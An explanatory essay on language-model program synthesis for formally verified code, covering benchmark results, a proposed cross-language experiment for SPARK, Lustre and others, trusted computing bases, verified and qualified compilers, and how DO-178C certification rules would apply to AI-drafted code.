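*LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, by Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, compares a language model that writes Java with program synthesis that uses no language model. The comparison used 57 small specifications from 15 methods. A developer had already broken each method into steps, and the model wrote only the statements for one step. For example, if a program searching for the largest element of an array keeps the position of the largest so far in `i` and has just found a larger one at `j`, the right answer is `i = j;`.

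Each model tried each task ten times without feedback, and the verifier KeY checked the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 79% of runs, and GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 67% to 72%. The conventional tool, which searches for a solution with an SMT solver, solved six of the 57 tasks, or 10.5%.

The conventional tool is an extreme case of restriction. It supports only basic assignments and arithmetic, so it couldn't attempt most of the tasks, including any that needed a method call or a change to an array. It was dependable within those limits. On the six tasks it solved, Claude passed in only 50 of 60 runs, while Gemini and Grok passed in all 60.

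About 14% of the models' failed runs contained correct code that KeY couldn't verify, all of it calling a recursive function. Another 41% contained no code at all. Most tasks either passed in all ten runs or failed in all ten, so asking again would not have helped much.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would change the language and keep everything else the same. No existing benchmark does this for SPARK. *P³* (2026) lists eight benchmarks for verified code, and all of them use Lean, Dafny or Verus. The 26 tasks that an Ada programmer translated for the vericoding benchmark are a start. However, the published SPARK scores come from one small model, while the 79.9% average for the same tasks in Dafny comes from nine frontier models.

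The researchers would write each task in SPARK, C, Rust, Dafny and Lean, with contracts that experts had matched. Each task would have a version with 32-bit integers and another with unbounded integers, and every version would need a proved solution to show that it can be solved. If two languages gave different results on about 30% of tasks, the researchers would need roughly 230 tasks, compared with AlgoVeri's 77, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

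The same models would attempt every version, with the same agent software and the same number of tries. Half of the runs would include a few pages of notes on the language. If the models did badly in SPARK without the notes and well with them, the cause would be their unfamiliarity with SPARK rather than the language itself.

A fair budget has to cover the model and the prover together, not just the prover's time, because in Lean the model does much of the work that an SMT solver does in SPARK. *A benchmark for SPARK proof work* suggests measuring the energy each uses, including on failed tasks. It also proposes running hidden tests on the proved programs, since a proof against a weak contract is easy to get in any language.

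A comparison limited to tasks that every language can express would still favour the restricted languages, because it would leave out the programs they can't express. The researchers should therefore also draw a random sample of real components and record how many each language can express without a redesign. Lustre would need its own set of tasks, such as thermostats and cruise controls, for which programs in the other languages would implement the function that computes one step. Those tasks should include properties that depend on many earlier steps, because a C or Rust programmer would have to write the invariants that Kind 2 can often find automatically.

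## What separates proved source code from a certified system?

GNATprove and Kind 2 check source code, but an aircraft runs machine code on a particular processor. A proof applies to the running system only if the whole trusted base is sound. Philipp describes what that base contains for the secunet collection. Aviation regulators require more, including evidence about how people wrote the requirements and tested the result.

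### What the secunet proofs rest on

Philipp calls the prover the "trust anchor" because it limits reliance on a particular language model. But the prover consists of GNATprove itself, Why3 and four solvers. GNATprove accepts an obligation as soon as one solver reports a proof, so a fault in any of the four could cause it to accept a false statement. Adding a solver proves more obligations but introduces another program that has to be correct. The two proofs in Isabelle/HOL are safer in this respect because a small kernel checks every step, although they still depend on GNATprove and Why3 to produce the right formula.

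The proofs concern the meaning of SPARK source code. GNAT, the Ada compiler in the GCC family, turns that source into machine code, and nobody has proved that it preserves the meaning. If its optimiser wrongly treated machine integers as mathematical ones, it could shorten `Lo + (Hi - Lo) / 2` to the algebraically equal `(Lo + Hi) / 2` and bring back the overflow the programmer had removed. GNATprove would not detect this, because it never examines the machine code. Philipp accepts this risk for the whole collection.

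The proofs also rely on unchecked contracts for code outside SPARK, such as the routines that obtain random numbers from Linux. A contract can require a routine to fill a buffer with 32 bytes, but it can't require the bytes to be unpredictable. If the routine returned the same bytes every time, the proofs would still hold, but an attacker could work out the keys.

The only separate entry for hardware in Philipp's list is a warning about leaks through the processor's internal workings. But every proof assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly and that memory keeps what the program stores in it. For the messaging program, the trusted base also includes Muen, a small kernel that keeps components apart.

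Proofs also depend on a model of the program's surroundings. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a chapter of Pothon and Ochem's *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (2025), presents a proved routine that checks whether every word in a region of flash memory holds the value 255. A simplified version of its loop body reads:

```ada
if Zone (I) /= 255 then
   Result := Not_OK;
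   Failure.Value := Zone (I);
   exit;
end if;
```

AdaCore has commented out the lines that would declare `Zone` as hardware memory, so GNATprove treats it as an ordinary array that only the program can change. In the proof, both reads of a cell must therefore return the same value. A failing memory cell might return 0 the first time and 255 the second, and the routine would then report a fault but record a healthy value as the evidence. The proof is correct for the array, but it does not cover this kind of failure, which such a check may need to handle.

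The last entry on Philipp's list is the development process, which includes the toolchain, the published test data and the tests the agent wrote. Nobody audited those tests separately. Philipp suggests having several agents implement the same standard independently and comparing the results. This is an old technique called N-version programming, which used to be too expensive. It works only if the agents make different mistakes, and Philipp expects researchers could now test cheaply whether they do.

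### Qualified compilers and proved compilers

Lustre users have stronger evidence for the step from source code to machine code. SCADE's code generator, KCG, is qualified, meaning its makers have given certification authorities detailed evidence of how they developed and tested it. According to Colaço and colleagues, the team first formally specified the language and each translation step. The rules for the compiler's checks fill about 100 pages, and the detailed design fills more than 1,000. Developers wrote about 50,000 lines of OCaml from the specification, and an independent team tested the compiler against it. The team also had to persuade assessors that OCaml, an unusual choice for such a tool in 2005, was suitable.

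Qualification doesn't prove that KCG is correct. The testers could try only some programs, so a fault might remain in a combination of features they didn't try. *Trusted Compilation for Synchronous Dataflow Language Based on Pushdown Automata* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also objects that users can't see how KCG works. KCG produces mainly C and Ada, so a project still needs an ordinary compiler to turn that output into machine code.

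Vélus has a proof that covers every program it successfully compiles. Its developers wrote and proved most of it in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. They connected it to CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, so the guarantee extends to assembly code. The main theorem appears in Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet's *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines*. In simplified form:

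> If Vélus compiles program G to assembly code A, and G's main node turns inputs x₀, x₁, … of the declared types into outputs y₀, y₁, …, then A reads x₀, writes y₀, reads x₁, writes y₁, and so on forever.

The first condition allows Vélus to reject a program, even a harmless one. Patiachvili (2025), in *Inlining in a Verified Synchronous Language Compiler*, gives this example:

```lustre
node swap (x, y: int) returns (y2, x2: int);
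let
  x2 = x;
  y2 = y;
tel
```

If another node contains the equation `(y, z) = swap(x, z)`, then `z` equals `x` and `y` equals `z`, so no value depends on itself. But Vélus can't compile this call, because it normally compiles `swap` as a single unit that needs both inputs before it can produce either output. Replacing the call with the equations of `swap` solves the problem. To add this step to the compiler, Patiachvili had to prove that it preserves types, clocks and the program's meaning.

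The second condition fails if the program has no defined output, for example because it divides by zero. The theorem starts from the program as the compiler parsed it, so it doesn't cover mistakes in reading the source file. It also doesn't guarantee a limit on how long each step takes.

Even with a proved compiler, Kind 2's default mathematical integers don't match machine arithmetic. Kind 2's proof about `sum` and the proof of Vélus would both be right, but they use different meanings of `int`. *Verifying Synchronous Dataflow Programs with SMTCoq* (2026) proposes proving properties against the same definition of the language that the compiler's proof uses. An SMT solver searches for a proof, and the tool rebuilds the result as a Rocq proof, so nobody has to trust the solver.

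Translation validation is a third approach, in which a tool checks each compiled program against its source. The compiler needs no proof, so its developers can change it more freely. Yu and colleagues apply this idea to the translation from Lustre to C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a similar check for Copilot, a language close to Lustre for programs that monitor other systems. However, the check may fail on a correctly compiled program. Floating-point operations caused difficulties for Copilot, and the report suggests that a Rocq formalisation like those available to Vélus could overcome them. According to the report, though, a proved compiler for Copilot would probably take considerable resources.

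A mathematical proof does not automatically qualify a tool. Colaço and colleagues wanted to develop a machine-checked proof for KCG, but warned in 2017 that fitting such work into certification standards was not only a scientific problem.

### What aviation rules require

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE publishes the European equivalent. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the FAA, recognises the standard as one acceptable way to meet its requirements. Applicants who choose it must follow every part that applies to them. The FAA aligned this guidance as far as it could with that of the European regulator, EASA.

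The relevant companion documents are DO-333 on formal methods, DO-331 on development from models such as SCADE diagrams, and DO-330 on tool qualification. DO-333 and DO-331 add to or change the main standard's objectives, and applicants can't use either on its own.

DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which describe the behaviour of the whole program, from low-level requirements, which describe its parts. SPARK contracts can serve as low-level requirements. The table, based mainly on AdaCore's analysis, shows how far proving those contracts helps with certification.

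| Objective | Can a SPARK proof meet it? |
|---|---|
| The source code meets its low-level requirements | Yes, if they are contracts |
| The source code follows the planned data flow | Yes, if contracts state it |
| The source code has no overflows or reads of unset variables | Yes |
| The machine code meets its low-level requirements | Partly, with separate evidence about the compiler |
| Each requirement can be traced to the code | Only from the contract to the code; people must link the contract to the requirements above it |
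| The requirements are right | No, people must review them |
| The complete program works on the target computer | No, this needs tests |

Replacing low-level tests with proof means that the compiler must be trusted again. Tests run the machine code, so they check the compiler's output as well as the source code. A proof checks only the source code, so DO-333 requires evidence that the machine code keeps the proved properties. AdaCore calls this "an open topic". The options include studying how the compiler translates each construct, or running the higher-level tests once with the SPARK contracts switched on as run-time checks. If no contract fails, AdaCore considers this sufficient evidence about the compiler.

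That seems optimistic. The tests cover only some inputs, and code proved only free of run-time errors may have few contracts to check. Turning on contract checks also changes the machine code, so the tested program may not be identical to the one used in flight.

Testing also helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for, because they measure which parts of the program the tests reach. If they use proof instead, DO-333 requires them to verify every assumption, show that the requirements are complete, and look for unintended data flows and unnecessary code. An example from AdaCore's own chapter shows why completeness matters. The following procedure, a simplified version of that example, should replace every X in an array with Y:

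```ada
procedure Replace (V : in out Vector; X, Y : Integer)
  with Pre  => X /= Y,
       Post => (for all K in V'Range =>
                  (if V'Old (K) = X then V (K) = Y));
```

The contract doesn't require elements other than X to stay the same. A body that set every element to Y as soon as it found one X would pass the proof. It would also pass a data-flow check, because the result still depends on the old array, X and Y. A reviewer who asked what should happen to the other elements would find the gap.

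*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the draft of DO-333, says that the supplement doesn't remove the need for tests and that a formal model must be a conservative representation of the real system. Kind 2's mathematical integers aren't conservative if the compiled program can overflow, so engineers would have to rule out overflow separately or use machine integers.

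### Which tools need qualification

DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 if engineers rely on its output without checking it, because it could put an error into the aircraft. A verification tool can only miss an error, so it usually needs TQL-5, the level AdaCore assumes for GNATprove's data flow checks. The FAA lists TQL-4 for verification tools at levels A and B if their results are used to justify skipping other work. The stricter level is reasonable because a missed error then has fewer chances of being found later.

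Proof tools had rarely gone through this process when NASA began to study it, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins carried out a simulated qualification of Kind 2 under a NASA contract and published the documents to help regulators and applicants. In a related study, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system. They gave examples of the evidence each method can supply but didn't attempt a complete certification.

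### How the rules would apply to a language model

DO-178C and the FAA's 2017 guidance both predate language models that could write useful programs, but their rules on tools suggest how an applicant could use one. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A model that drafts SPARK code probably wouldn't need qualification if the code went through the same reviews, proofs and tests as code from a person.

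A company that wanted to skip some of those checks because it trusted the model would have to qualify the model, at TQL-1 for level A software. That looks impractical. Testers could compare KCG's output with a formal description of the correct translation, but no such description exists for a request in English. A model can also give different answers to the same request, and a new version would need fresh evidence.

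An agent's contracts and tests need as much attention as its code. A contract that serves as a low-level requirement must be reviewed against the requirement above it, even if GNATprove has proved that the code satisfies the contract. For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks. An applicant who used a second copy of the same model for these checks would have to explain why it counts as independent.
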